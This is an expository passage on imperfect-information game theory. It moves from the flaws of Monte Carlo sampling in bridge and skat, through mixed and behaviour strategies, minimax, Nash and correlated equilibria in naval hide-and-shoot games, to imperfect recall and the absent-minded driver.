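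Ian Frank and David Basin analysed this error in 1998 and called it strategy fusion, because the method merges plans that suit different worlds into one plan that nobody can follow. In *Understanding the Success of Perfect Information Monte Carlo Sampling* (2010), Long, Sturtevant and colleagues stress that, in Frank and Basin's analysis, examining more worlds does not help, and the error leads to a bad move only if the best answer to a later choice differs between worlds and an alternative move is really better. If the undefended prize were worth 0.4, the method would still value the attack at twice its worth, but attacking would be right.

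The order of the decisions matters too. If the shooter's first move were a choice between firing at A, firing at B and taking the prize, the method would correctly value each shot at 0.5, because it evaluates the same immediate move in every world. The error arises at later moves, where the method lets the player choose separately in each world. Long and colleagues suggest that it therefore tends to treat early moves as unimportant and the critical decisions as still to come.

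The method also undervalues information. Suppose a scout plane can find the ship, but using it lowers the payoff by 0.1. Scouting and then firing is worth 0.9, which beats both the prize and a blind shot. But the method treats the ship as already visible in every world, so scouting only subtracts 0.1 and the blind shot still scores higher. *The Role of Imperfect Information*, a book chapter on game-playing programs, points out that averaging also misjudges moves meant to deceive the opponent, because it treats the opponent as someone who sees everything and so can't be deceived.

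Frank and Basin found these errors in bridge, where one player, the declarer, plays their own cards and a partner's exposed cards against two opponents with hidden hands. Cazenave and Ventos (2019), in *The αμ Search Algorithm for the Game of Bridge*, describe a deal in which the declarer's side has every high spade except the queen. The declarer can win all four spade tricks by trapping the queen, but has to guess which opponent holds it. Averaging predicts four tricks every time because the declarer doesn't have to guess when the cards are face up, but the real chance of winning all four is 50%. A good player would first play other suits to learn something about how the spades are divided, but averaging gives a program no reason to do this because it already predicts all four tricks.

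### When the opponent chooses which decisions you face

Frank and Basin called the other error non-locality. An opponent who knows the hidden facts can steer play towards the decisions that suit them, so the value of a decision may depend on parts of the tree that do not follow from it.

Long and colleagues illustrate this with a small tree that we can turn into a naval game. The storm leaves the ship in harbour A or B with equal probability, and its captain knows which. Harbour A has a back channel, and a captain who leaves through it ends the game and wins a point. A captain in A always leaves, so if the shooter gets to fire, the ship must be in B. A shooter who averages over the two harbours doesn't take into account how the turn came about, so still gives each harbour a probability of one half and picks between them at random.

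Cazenave and Ventos show that the error can remain even if the declarer chooses one card for all possible deals. Their example has three equally likely deals, and the opponents, who see all the cards, choose between two lines of play. In one line, the declarer wins only in deal 1. In the other, the declarer can play, say, a heart, which wins only in deal 1, or a club, which wins in deals 2 and 3.

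The heart is the better plan, even though the club, taken by itself, wins in two deals out of three. If the declarer plans to play the club, the opponents choose this line in deal 1 and the other line in deals 2 and 3, and the declarer never wins. A declarer who plans to play the heart wins in deal 1 whichever line the opponents choose, and so wins one time in three. Like the shooter who always fires at A, a declarer who plays the club picks the best move on the given odds and forgets that the opponents can change them.

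In practice, how much averaging hurts play varies a great deal. In *Finding Optimal Strategies for Imperfect Information Games*, Frank, Basin and Matsubara (1998) tested it on a large set of bridge problems. It solved 66% of them, while a method they designed to avoid its errors solved over 95%. But Long and colleagues found that averaging did little harm in skat, a German card game for three players. They compared it with a near-equilibrium solution on 3,000 games that were still undecided with three tricks to go, and averaging lost 0.42 tournament points per deal. Only about 15% of games are undecided that late, so the expected loss over a tournament of 180 deals was about 11 points. The standard deviation of a player's score in such a tournament is 778 points.

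Long and colleagues also tested the method on artificial game trees and found that it did worst where a player's last move often still decides who wins. Skat suits the method better than poker does, because every card played reveals something and the information sets shrink quickly. Two recent papers, *MAPLE* (2026) and *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026), still name strategy fusion and non-locality as the method's main defects, though the second paper also notes that the method plays bridge and skat well.

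### What still works against a fixed opponent

A shooter facing the storm can work backwards over information sets instead of single histories, without averaging over visible worlds. At the aiming decision each harbour has probability 1/2, so each shot is worth 0.5. The prize is worth 0.6, so the shooter takes it. The same approach works against any opponent whose strategy is known and fixed, because such an opponent is in effect another source of chance.

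Parker, Nau and Subrahmanian prove in *Paranoia versus Overconfidence in Imperfect-Information Games* that this procedure finds a best strategy against the given opponent. The first pass through the tree, from the start downwards, calculates the player's beliefs. For each history h, let r(h) be the product of the probabilities of all chance and opponent moves leading to h. The player's belief in h is r(h) divided by the sum of r over all histories in the same information set. The second pass, from the end upwards, values each move at an information set by the average value of what follows it, weighted by these beliefs, and keeps the best move.

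The player's own past choices do not appear in r(h). With perfect recall, all the histories in an information set contain the same earlier moves by that player, so the probabilities of those moves cancel out. The beliefs can therefore be calculated before the player has decided on any moves, which avoids the circular dependence between p and q.

Suppose a hider, out of habit, chooses A three times in four. As in the original game, a hit scores 1 in A and 2 in B. The shooter can fire at once or first give up 0.1 points to send a scout plane, whose report is correct four times in five.

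| Report | Chance of this report | Belief in A | Fire at A | Fire at B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A" | 0.65 | 12/13 | 12/13 | 2/13 |
| "B" | 0.35 | 3/7 | 3/7 | 8/7 |

The plane reports "A" with probability 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.65. In 0.6 of all games the report is "A" and the ship is at A, so the probability that the ship is at A after that report is 0.6/0.65 = 12/13. Working backwards, the shooter should fire wherever the plane reports the ship, which scores 0.65 × 12/13 + 0.35 × 8/7 = 1 on average, or 0.9 after the 0.1 deduction for using the plane. Firing at once scores 0.75 at A and 0.5 at B, so the shooter should send the plane. This plan includes no random choices, and *Search in Imperfect Information Games* notes that a player never needs them against a fixed opponent.

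The quality of the result depends on the assumption about the opponent. Parker and colleagues compared two simple assumptions. A "paranoid" player assumes that the opponent will always make the most damaging move, which works well in chess. An "overconfident" player assumes that the opponent moves at random. In the original two-harbour game, the paranoid shooter expects every shot to miss, so it has no reason to prefer one harbour to the other. The overconfident shooter assumes that the ship is equally likely to be in either harbour and fires at B, for an expected score of 1. In experiments with several games, including kriegspiel, a form of chess in which players can't see each other's pieces, the overconfident programs did better, and their lead grew as the players received less information.

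Neither assumption protects against an opponent who learns. A hider who notices that the shooter always fires at B will always choose A. The hider with the habit can also change it. If the shooter trusts the scout plane, the ship is hit four times in five, for 1 point in A or 2 points in B. The hider should therefore always choose A, which cuts the shooter's average from 0.9 to 0.7. The shooter should then stop sending the plane and always fire at A, for a full point, and the hider should respond by moving to B.

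## Why must players sometimes choose at random?

Predictable hiders and shooters both lose to an opponent who learns their habits. Anstee's *A version of Battleship* describes how to exploit a six-year-old's predictability at rock-paper-scissors. You guess that the child will start with rock, so you play paper. You then guess that the child will try paper next, so you play scissors. This doesn't work on older opponents, who are making guesses about you too. An opponent might work out any rule you use to choose your moves.

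A lottery avoids this problem, because an opponent who knows the odds still doesn't know the move. Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, defines a mixed strategy as a list of non-negative numbers, one for each of the player's pure strategies, that add up to 1. The numbers are the probabilities of drawing each plan. If player 1 draws plan i with probability xᵢ, player 2 draws plan j with probability yⱼ, and player 1 gets aᵢⱼ when those two plans meet, then player 1's average payoff is

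U(x, y) = the sum of xᵢyⱼaᵢⱼ over all pairs of plans i and j.

### A two-cell ship on a six-cell board

Anstee's naval game shows that players who choose at random must also use the right odds. The hider places a two-cell ship on a board of two rows and three columns, and the shooter fires once.

| 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 6 |

The hider gets 1 for a miss and −1 for a hit, and the shooter gets the opposite. Of the seven placements, four are horizontal (1-2, 2-3, 4-5 and 5-6) and three are vertical (1-4, 2-5 and 3-6).

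The obvious lottery gives each placement a probability of 1/7. A corner cell belongs to only two placements, while each of the middle cells, 2 and 5, belongs to three. A shot at a corner hits with probability 2/7, which leaves the hider with an average of 5/7 − 2/7 = 3/7. A shot at a middle cell hits with probability 3/7, and the hider's average drops to 1/7. A shooter who knows the hider's odds will fire at a middle cell, so this lottery guarantees the hider an average of only 1/7.

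If the shooter always picks the middle cells, the hider can switch to the left or right column and win every time. The players would then keep switching in response to each other, as in the two-harbour game.

The hider can stop the chase by choosing at random among the three vertical placements, each with probability 1/3. Together, these placements cover each cell exactly once, so any shot has a 1/3 chance of hitting the ship. The hider's average payoff is therefore 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3, wherever the shooter fires.

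The placements 1-2, 4-5 and 3-6 also fill the board without overlapping, as do their mirror images, 2-3, 5-6 and 1-4. Choosing among the three placements in either set with equal probability also guarantees 1/3, and so does any mixture of the three lotteries.

The shooter can hold the hider to 1/3 by firing at each of the six cells with equal probability. Every placement covers two cells out of six, so every placement is hit one time in three. The shooter can also choose equally among cells 2, 4 and 6. If we colour the board like a chessboard, these are the three cells of one colour, and a two-cell ship always covers one cell of each colour. (Anstee's notes list this strategy without the factor of 1/3 that makes its entries probabilities.)

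The same reasoning solves the one-shot game on any board that two-cell pieces can fill. On a ten-by-ten board, the hider divides the grid into 50 such pieces and picks one at random, so any shot hits with probability 1/50. Choosing equally among all 180 placements would be slightly worse for the hider, because four of them cover each cell away from the edge, so a shot there would hit with probability 4/180, or 1/45.

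### Why two matching guarantees settle the matter

Anstee finds these strategies with a linear program, which is a problem of maximising or minimising a weighted sum under constraints that are also weighted sums. Let x₁₂ be the probability that the ship covers cells 1 and 2, and so on. The hider wants the largest number z that satisfies

z ≤ 1 − 2(x₁₂ + x₁₄), for a shot at cell 1,

z ≤ 1 − 2(x₁₂ + x₂₃ + x₂₅), for a shot at cell 2,

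and four similar conditions for the other cells, where the seven probabilities are non-negative and add up to 1. The sum in brackets is the chance of a hit, and a hit costs the hider 2 points compared with a miss. So z is the average that the hider can be sure of. The program needs no conditions for a shooter who also uses a lottery, because an average of several results can't be lower than the lowest of them.

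The shooter has a matching program, called the dual. Let y₁ be the probability of firing at cell 1, and so on. The shooter wants the smallest number w that satisfies

w ≥ 1 − 2(y₁ + y₂), for a ship on cells 1 and 2,

and six similar conditions for the other placements. Here w is the most that the hider can average.

Suppose the hider uses a lottery that guarantees an average result of at least z, and the shooter uses one that limits the average to at most w. Both bounds must hold when they play each other, so z can never exceed w. The vertical placements give z = 1/3, and uniform shooting gives w = 1/3. No lottery can therefore guarantee the hider more than 1/3, and none can limit the hider to less. Both strategies are optimal, and 1/3 is the value of the game.

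This argument proves that a pair of matching guarantees is optimal, but not that every game has such a pair. John von Neumann proved that in 1928. His minimax theorem says that in every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many pure strategies there is a number v, the value, such that

max over x of (min over y of U(x, y)) = v = min over y of (max over x of U(x, y)).

On the left, player 1 has to announce a lottery first and player 2 replies to it. On the right, player 2 announces first. By the theorem, both orders give the same result. The order can matter if players are limited to pure strategies. In Anstee's game, a hider who has to announce the placement always loses, which gives a result of −1, and a shooter who has to announce the cell always misses, which gives 1. With lotteries, the result is 1/3 in either order. *Hide-and-Seek Game with Capacitated Locations and Imperfect Detection*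 (2023) points out that neither player can benefit from seeing the other's mixed strategy in advance. A player could benefit from seeing the result of the draw.

The minimax theorem was not obvious at the time. According to *Zero-Sum Two-Person Games*, the mathematician Émile Borel suspected that some games might have no value even with mixed strategies. In October 1947 George Dantzig explained his early ideas on linear programming to von Neumann, who responded with a lecture on duality, which pairs each linear program with another called its dual. Von Stengel (2022), in *Zero-Sum Games and Linear Programming Duality*, shows that the minimax theorem follows easily from the duality theorem, which says that a program and its dual have the same optimal value whenever both have solutions. Dantzig's 1951 proof of the converse, that the minimax theorem implies the duality theorem, has a gap that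 von Stengel's paper repairs, although many authors have treated the two results as equivalent.

### Equilibrium beyond zero-sum games

Nash's existence theorem covers any number of players, whose payoffs need not be opposed. It says that every finite game has at least one equilibrium if the players may use mixed strategies. The 1951 proof starts from any list of mixed strategies, one per player, and adjusts it. For each pure strategy, it calculates how much the player would gain by switching to that strategy while the others stayed as they were, and counts the gain as zero if the switch would not help. It then sets

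new probability = (old probability + gain) / (1 + total of the player's gains).

Suppose that in Anstee's game the hider uses all seven placements with equal probability and the shooter fires at cells 2 and 5 with equal probability. The hider averages 1/7. Always choosing the left column, or always the right, would earn 1, a gain of 6/7, and no other placement would improve the hider's average. The adjustment raises the probability of each of these two columns from 1/7 to 7/19 and lowers that of each other placement to 1/19. The shooter's probabilities don't change because the shooter is already firing at the best cells.

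The adjustment is continuous, meaning that small changes in the old probabilities produce only small changes in the new ones. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a result from topology, guarantees that such an adjustment leaves some list of strategies unchanged. That list is an equilibrium, because no player can gain by switching plans. At least one plan in each player's mix has a payoff no higher than the player's average, so its gain is zero. If some other plan had a positive gain, the division would reduce the first plan's probability, and the list would change. The proof doesn't show how to find the equilibrium, since repeating the adjustment need not lead there.

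In a two-player zero-sum game, any optimal strategy for one player forms an equilibrium with any optimal strategy for the other. Other games can lack this property. In one of Nash's examples, two players each choose between two options, and both get 1 if their choices match and lose 10 if they don't. Both ways of matching are equilibria, but if the players follow different ones, both lose 10. *Computing Optimal Equilibria and Mechanisms via Learning in Zero-Sum Extensive-Form Games* (Zhang, Farina and colleagues, 2023) argues that a single equilibrium can count as a complete solution of a two-player zero-sum game, but that in other games one also has to ask which equilibrium the players will reach.

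### When both players hide and shoot

In the three-cell game, a player loses 2 points for losing a ship and gains 1 for sinking one. Farina and colleagues report that in the Nash equilibrium with the highest total payoff, both players hide their ships and fire uniformly at random. Each player makes a new random choice at every decision, so these are behaviour strategies.

| Shot | Chance that play gets this far | Chance of a hit | Chance that this shot ends the game |
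|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1's first | 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Player 2's first | 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/9 |
| Player 1's second | 4/9 | 1/2 | 2/9 |
| Player 2's second | 2/9 | 1/2 | 1/9 |

Each player has three cells to choose from on the first shot and two on the second. Player 1 sinks the other ship with probability 1/3 + 2/9 = 5/9, and player 2 does so with probability 2/9 + 1/9 = 1/3. In the remaining 1/9 of games, both ships survive. Player 1's advantage comes entirely from firing first.

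Neither player gains by changing strategy if the other doesn't. If the opponent fires at random, every hiding place is equally safe, and if the opponent hides at random, every untried cell is equally likely to hold the ship. But both players do worse than the 0 they would each get if nobody sank a ship. Player 1 averages 5/9 − 2 × 1/3 = −1/9 and player 2 averages 1/3 − 2 × 5/9 = −7/9, for a total of −8/9.

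The players can't agree to miss, because any untried cell might hold the opponent's ship and neither player can be sure of missing. Each also has a strong reason to aim well, since sinking the opponent's ship ends the game and protects their own.

### A mediator who recommends shots

A mediator who can recommend moves, but not enforce them, makes peace more likely. Before play begins, the mediator randomly draws a pair of complete plans, one for each player, from a joint probability distribution that both players know. The recommendations are like sealed envelopes, one for each information set, which a player may open only on reaching that set. A player who disobeys a recommendation gets no more of them. If neither player can gain by disobeying at any point, the arrangement is an extensive-form correlated equilibrium.

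Von Stengel and Forges introduced extensive-form correlated equilibrium in 2008. It extends Aumann's correlated equilibrium of 1974, in which a mediator recommends a whole plan to each player at the start. In the extended version, players learn each recommended move only when they have to make it. A player then knows less about what the mediator has told the opponent, which makes it easier to give that player a reason to follow the recommendations.

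In the three-cell game, the mediator recommends a random hiding place to each player, so it knows where both ships should be and can recommend deliberate misses. In the arrangement with the highest total payoff, the shots go as follows.

| Shot | Chance that play gets this far | Chance of a hit | Chance that this shot ends the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1's first | 1 | 2/27 | 2/27 |
| Player 2's first | 25/27 | 0 | 0 |
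| Player 1's second | 25/27 | 2/5 | 10/27 |
| Player 2's second | 5/9 | 1/2 | 5/18 |

Both ships now survive with probability 5/18, which is 2.5 times as often as before, and the total payoff rises from −8/9 to −13/18.

Player 1 has a strong incentive to disobey the first recommendation. Player 2's ship is almost certainly in one of the other two cells, so a shot at one of them picked at random would sink it with probability 25/54. But if the shot misses, the mediator can have player 2 fire at player 1's ship, without player 2 knowing that player 1 disobeyed. The mediator has prepared an envelope for every shot player 1 might fire, and can write the cell containing player 1's ship in the envelopes for shots it did not recommend. Player 2 opens the envelope and fires at that cell, expecting another deliberate miss, but hits the ship.

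Player 2 faces a similar choice at the next shot. The recommended cell is certainly empty, so each of the others holds player 1's ship with probability 1/2. If player 2 fires at one of them and misses, the mediator reveals player 2's ship and player 1 sinks it. Disobeying therefore gives player 2 an average payoff of 1/2 × 1 − 1/2 × 2 = −1/2. If player 2 obeys, player 1 sinks the ship with probability 2/5, and otherwise player 2 has an even chance of sinking player 1's ship with the last shot. The average payoff is −2 × 2/5 + 3/5 × 1/2 = −1/2, the same as for disobeying.

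Obeying and disobeying also have the same average payoff at player 1's second decision. The recommended cell holds the ship with probability 2/5 and the other untried cell with probability 3/5. Disobeying averages 3/5 × 1 − 2/5 × 2 = −1/5, because a miss again reveals the location of player 1's own ship. Obeying averages 2/5 × 1 − 3/5 × 1/2 × 2 = −1/5. With the other shots as they are, 2/5 is the only probability at which both players obey. If it were any higher, player 2 would have disobeyed one shot earlier, and if it were any lower, player 1 would disobey now.

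The first shot hits with probability 2/27 because the mediator's arrangement must give player 1 an average of at least −1/9, which player 1 can guarantee by ignoring the mediator and hiding and firing at random. Once the first shot has missed, player 1 can expect only −1/5. A first shot that hits with probability g raises the average to −1/9 if g − (1 − g)/5 = −1/9, which gives g = 2/27. Player 1 therefore gains nothing from the mediator on average, while player 2's average rises from −7/9 to −11/18.

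As the penalty for losing a ship rises, the threat becomes stronger, and Farina and colleagues find that the chance of a peaceful end approaches 1/3. If the penalty were only 1 point, the game would be zero-sum and the mediator could not change the average payoffs, because each player can secure the value of the game without help. The threat also depends on the order of play, since a player can only punish a shot that comes before their own.

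Finding a good arrangement can be set up as a zero-sum game in which the mediator chooses recommendations and an imaginary opponent looks for a profitable way to disobey them. Farina and colleagues use this idea to compute arrangements for the naval game, and Zhang and colleagues extend it to several other kinds of mediation.

### Why mix if every choice pays the same?

*Optimal Pure Strategies for a Discrete Search Game* (2023) calls the use of mixed strategies a major criticism of game theory. The difficulty arises because Nash's equilibrium condition allows a player to give positive probability only to pure strategies that are best against the other players' strategies. All the strategies in the mix must therefore have the same expected payoff. In Anstee's game, a hider facing a shooter who fires uniformly averages 1/3 with any of the seven placements. The hider could always use the left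 column and do just as well, which raises the question of why the hider should choose at random, and why with these particular odds.

In a zero-sum game, one good reason to choose at random is security. An opponent can exploit a hider who always uses the left column, just as an opponent can exploit a player who always fires at A in the two-harbour game. The lottery over the three vertical placements averages 1/3 against every shooter, even one who knows the hider's strategy. The hider therefore has a reason to mix without having to predict the shooter correctly.

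Playing safe in this way can mean winning less against a predictable opponent. If the shooter fires at cell 2 in every game, a hider who mixes equally over the vertical placements still averages only 1/3, although hiding in either end column would win every time. Against an inexperienced player, such as a young child, it may be better to guess what they will do and play accordingly.

Security is also a weaker reason to randomize outside zero-sum games. In Nash's matching example, picking each option with probability 1/2 gives the best guarantee, an average of −4.5. But two players who can find a way to match get 1 each, so neither has much reason to want that guarantee. In some zero-sum games with hidden moves, a player can get the best guarantee without randomizing. *Optimal Pure Strategies for a Discrete Search Game* studies a searcher who looks for an object hidden in one of several boxes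 and may overlook it even in the right one. If every search takes equally long and has a 1/2 chance of finding the object when it is in the box searched, the searcher has an optimal pure strategy.

Harsanyi (1973) gave a different answer in *Games with randomly disturbed payoffs*. He supposed that the payoffs in a model leave out small private preferences. Each player acts on their own preferences without knowing the others'. To an outsider, the players then seem to choose at random, although each has a definite reason for their choice. Game theorists call this purification.

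In the two-cell game, a hit scores 1 and a miss scores nothing. Without private preferences, both players should choose left and right equally often. Now suppose the hider gets a small bonus for hiding on the left, equally likely to be anything from −0.1 to 0.3, and the shooter gets one for firing left, equally likely to be anything from −0.1 to 0.1. Each player sees only their own bonus.

Three hiders out of four have a positive bonus for the left, but in equilibrium only 50.5% of hiders go there. The shooter fires left 54.9% of the time, which makes the left more dangerous by 0.098, so only hiders whose bonus is larger than that choose it. If all the bonuses are ten times smaller, the shooter fires left 50.5% of the time and the hider goes left 50.005% of the time. As the bonuses shrink towards zero, both figures approach one half, even though no player draws lots and almost every player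 strictly prefers one side.

Harsanyi proved that in almost all games, any equilibrium is the limit of such pure-strategy equilibria as the private preferences shrink toward zero. This also explains the exact odds. If too many hiders went left, more shooters would fire left, and the hiders with the weakest preference for left would stop going there. The preferences must be private, because if the hider's bonus depended on a wind that the shooter could also feel, the shooter would know where to aim.

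Dilmé (2025), in *Sequential Equilibria in Mixed Strategies*, finds that purification excludes few equilibria when players move simultaneously but many in extensive games, because private preferences give every information set some chance of being reached. For example, it excludes the equilibrium of Selten's two-move game in which player 2's empty threat makes player 1 stop. If a few players with unusual preferences continued anyway, player 2 would almost always take the payoff of 1 instead of carrying out the threat, so the threat would no longer deter anyone.

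The probabilities can also describe what the opponent believes. The hider then picks a place for whatever reason, and "1/3 for each column" describes the shooter's uncertainty about it. The equilibrium is a pair of beliefs in which every move a player thinks the opponent might make is a best reply for the opponent. Nobody needs to draw lots, but the theory becomes less informative about behaviour. If the shooter fires uniformly, all seven placements are best replies, so even a hider who chose 2-3 in every game would be consistent with the theory.

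## What changes if a player forgets?

The players in the three-cell game had perfect recall, because they always remembered where their own ships were and where they had fired. Many results about hidden moves depend on perfect recall, which is different from perfect information. A poker player normally remembers their own cards and bets, and so has perfect recall without perfect information. *On the Foundations of Dynamic Games and Probability* (2025) proves that perfect information implies perfect recall, since a player who knows every earlier move also knows their own.

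Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, define perfect recall in terms of a player's experience. The experience exp(h) at a history h lists, in order, the information sets at which the player has moved on the way to h and the moves they made there. It ends with the information set that contains h. The player has perfect recall if

exp(h) = exp(h′) whenever h and h′ belong to the same information set of that player.

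When player 1 takes the first shot in the three-cell game, the history so far is one of three that differ only in the position of player 2's ship. Player 1's experience is the same in all three, so the condition holds. If player 1 forgot where their own ship was, all nine histories at this stage would form one information set. Some would follow "hide left" and others "hide right", so the condition would fail.

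*Conditional Recall* (2025) cites a result by Klaus Ritzberger that splits the definition into three independent requirements: players never forget what they did, never forget what they knew, and can always tell past, present and future decisions apart.

### One lottery or many

A player using a mixed strategy chooses a complete plan at random before play, while one using a behaviour strategy makes a separate random choice on reaching each information set. In 1953 Kuhn proved that if a player has perfect recall, every mixed strategy has a matching behaviour strategy that gives each ending the same probability as the mixed strategy does, whatever the other players do.

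Player 1 in the three-cell game has about 21 million pure strategies, and a mixed strategy needs a probability for each. A behaviour strategy needs only 26 numbers: two for each of the four information sets with three moves, and one for each of the 18 with two moves.

Manea, in *Extensive Form Games*, gives the formula for converting one into the other. Let σ(s) be the probability of drawing plan s, and let R(I) be the set of the player's plans that make it possible to reach information set I. The probability of choosing move a at I is then

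b(a | I) = (sum of σ(s) over the plans in R(I) that choose a at I) / (sum of σ(s) over all plans in R(I)).

If the denominator is zero, the player never reaches I, and any lottery there will do.

Suppose player 1 draws one of three plans, leaving aside the second shot.

| Plan | Probability |
|---|---|
| Hide left, fire left | 1/2 |
| Hide left, fire at the centre | 1/4 |
| Hide right, fire right | 1/4 |

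Under the behaviour strategy, player 1 first hides the ship on the left with probability 3/4 and on the right with probability 1/4. If the ship is on the left, player 1 must have drawn one of the first two plans, so the formula gives a probability of (1/2)/(3/4) = 2/3 for firing left and 1/3 for firing at the centre. If the ship is on the right, player 1 always fires right. Multiplying the probabilities along each path gives back the original mixture. For example, the probability of hiding left and firing left is 3/4 × 2/3 = 1/2.

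The proof uses perfect recall when it narrows down the plans. All the histories in I contain the same earlier moves by the player, so the same plans lead to each of them, and one lottery works for the whole set. If player 1 forgot where the ship was, they would have to use the same lottery after "hide left" and "hide right". They would then sometimes hide right and fire left, which none of the three plans does.

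Different mixed strategies can produce the same behaviour strategy. In the convoy game, one captain might toss a coin to choose between "always strike" and "always shadow". Another might toss the coin only after seeing which way the convoy goes. The first captain's choices after North and South are linked, but only one of them comes up in any game, so the link makes no difference.

Converting a behaviour strategy into a mixed strategy is simpler. The probability of a plan is the product of the probabilities of its moves. This works even without perfect recall, as long as no play of the game passes through the same information set twice.

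### When a player forgets the first move

In Manea's standard counterexample, player 1 chooses A or B, player 2 chooses L or R, and player 1 then chooses C or D after forgetting whether they chose A or B. Player 1 uses a mixed strategy that selects the plan (A, C) or the plan (B, D), each with probability 1/2. If player 2 chooses L, the moves are A, L, C half the time and B, L, D the other half.

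Under the corresponding behaviour strategy, player 1 tosses one coin to choose between A and B and another to choose between C and D. This produces four paths with probability 1/4 each, including (A, L, D) and (B, L, C), which the mixed strategy never produces. Changing the odds doesn't help, because player 1 can avoid both unwanted paths only by not randomising at all.

This can lower a player's score. Suppose that A and B are harbours where a commander can hide a ship, and that the choices C and D send a tanker to A and B respectively. The enemy shells one harbour. The commander scores 1 if the ship escapes the shells and gets its fuel, and 0 otherwise. Under the mixed strategy, the tanker always goes to the ship's harbour and the enemy shells that harbour half the time, so the commander averages 1/2.

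With independent lotteries, let a be the chance of hiding in A and c the chance of sending the tanker there. The commander averages (1 − a)(1 − c) if the enemy shells A and ac if the enemy shells B. The commander can guarantee at most 1/4, by setting a = c = 1/2. But the enemy can't hold the commander below 1/2, because the commander can always send both vessels to whichever harbour the enemy is less likely to shell. The two guarantees no longer match, so this zero-sum game has no equilibrium in behaviour strategies. It still has one in mixed strategies, by Nash's theorem.

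Thompson (1952), in *Behavior Strategies in Finite Games*, proved that if every mixed strategy has an equivalent behaviour strategy, the players must have perfect recall. The proof assumes that every decision offers at least two moves, because forgetting a forced move does not break the equivalence. Thompson also found games with forgetting in which behaviour strategies guarantee a player as much as mixed ones, whatever the payoffs, even though the two are not equivalent. Heymann and colleagues prove that perfect recall is both necessary and sufficient for the equivalence in games where players choose from a continuous range, such as any price between 0 and 1.

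*Kuhn's Theorem for Games of the Extensive Form with Unawareness* (Foo and Schipper, 2026) extends the theorem to players who have never thought of some of the possible moves. A captain who has never heard of submarines can't assign a probability to a submarine attack or plan a response to one. Foo and Schipper model this with several trees, some of which leave out moves that appear in others. A player's information set may lie in a smaller tree than the one where play is taking place.

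Perfect recall now also requires that players never lose awareness of a move they once knew about. Even then, a player who reaches a situation that no move they know of can explain might invent a false past. Foo and Schipper exclude such delusions with an extra condition, and then every mixed strategy again has an equivalent behaviour strategy. The converse fails unless a player's awareness stays constant along each path of play, a condition that rules out discovering new moves during a game.

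### Teams as forgetful players

A forgetful player may not be able to carry out a mixed strategy. *Solving Imperfect-Recall Games via Sum-of-Squares Optimization* (2026) points out that such a strategy coordinates moves at different information sets, which seems to require memory the player lacks. For example, a commander who remembered drawing the plan (A, C) would know that the ship was in A.

The difficulty disappears if the "player" is a team. Two officers can agree on (A, C) in the morning, and each can carry out one half without hearing from the other. Thompson cited teams as a reason to study behaviour strategies, because a team may be unable to agree on a common plan before play or to communicate during it.

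The two defenders in bridge have the same interests but different cards. We can treat them as one player who looks at one hand when it is that hand's turn, then forgets it before looking at the other. This combined player has imperfect recall even if both defenders have excellent memories.

Hillas and Kvasov, in *Backward Induction in Games without Perfect Recall*, analyse a game adapted from Kuhn that shows how much a common plan can be worth. They describe one player who forgets, but the game works equally well with two partners. A coin decides whether the first partner or the opponent starts. Whoever starts can either stop and lose 1 point for their side, or continue. If they continue, the second partner chooses S or D without knowing who started. S wins 2 points for the side that started, and D loses 2 points for that side.

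The pair's best mixed strategy is to play "continue, then S" with probability 1/4 and "stop, then D" with probability 3/4. It averages 3/8 of a point whatever the opponent does. If the partners draw lots separately, they can't guarantee more than zero, because the opponent can continue with the same probability as the first partner. The pair's average gains when one side starts then cancel its losses when the other side starts. The pair's advantage comes from a secret shared lottery. Bridge partners may not use one, because the laws of bridge forbid concealed agreements.

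A team can also get stuck on a bad plan. Suppose two captains who can't communicate score 2 if both sail north, 1 if both sail south, and nothing if they separate. If both plan to sail south, neither can improve the result by changing course alone. With perfect recall, a plan that no single change can improve is the best plan, but here both captains would have to change course to do better. *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* (2024) calls the result of reasoning separately like this a multiselves equilibrium. Finding the best joint plan can be computationally hard, even without an opponent.

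### The absent-minded driver

Piccione and Rubinstein's best-known example involves a more extreme kind of forgetting. A driver sits in a bar late at night, planning the way home. The first exit from the highway leads to a disastrous area, for a payoff of 0. The second leads home, for a payoff of 4. Driving past both leads to a motel, for a payoff of 1. The exits look identical, and on reaching one, the driver can't remember whether they have already passed the other.

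Both exits belong to one information set, although one comes after the other in the same trip. Piccione and Rubinstein call this absentmindedness. It can't occur in the naval games or in bridge, where players always know how many moves have come before.

A pure strategy must give the same instruction at both exits. "Exit" yields 0 and "continue" yields 1, so no pure strategy ever gets the driver home. A mixed strategy doesn't help, because it only chooses between these two plans. But a driver who tosses a fresh coin at each exit might continue at the first and leave at the second. If the probability of continuing is p, the average payoff is

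p × (1 − p) × 4 + p² × 1 = 4p − 3p².

The expected payoff is highest at p = 2/3, where it equals 4/3. A fair coin gives 1.25. Here a behaviour strategy achieves something that no mixed strategy can, the reverse of the harbour game.

In a one-player game, randomising can beat every pure strategy only if the player is absentminded, as J. R. Isbell showed in 1957. Otherwise, the average payoff changes linearly with the probability of a move, so always or never making the move is at least as good as any probability in between. The absentminded driver uses the same probability p twice on one trip, so the average payoff includes a p² term and peaks at a value of p between 0 and 1.

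An organisation can behave like the driver without forgetting anything. *Bargaining with Absentmindedness* (2025) gives the example of a bargaining committee with a standing mandate. Its members know the date, but they apply the same rule in every round of negotiation.

### Should the driver change the plan at an exit?

Suppose the driver leaves the bar intending to continue with probability 2/3, and then sees an exit. Every trip reaches the first exit and two trips in three reach the second, so three in five of the exits the driver sees are first exits. The driver therefore believes with probability 0.6 that this is the first exit.

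If the driver now picks a new p for this exit and any later one, the expected payoff is

0.6 × (4p − 3p²) + 0.4 × (4 − 3p).

Keeping p = 2/3 gives an expected payoff of 1.6, but switching to p = 1/3 gives 1.8. The driver wants to change the plan, although their preferences are the same and they knew all along that they would reach an exit. With perfect recall this never happens, because the best plan at the start remains best at every information set the player reaches.

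Planning on p = 1/3 from the start doesn't solve the problem, because the driver would then reach the second exit less often and so believe with probability 3/4 that the exit in view was the first. With that belief, p = 1/2 looks best. The only plan the driver never wants to revise is p = 4/9, which averages just 1.19 per trip.

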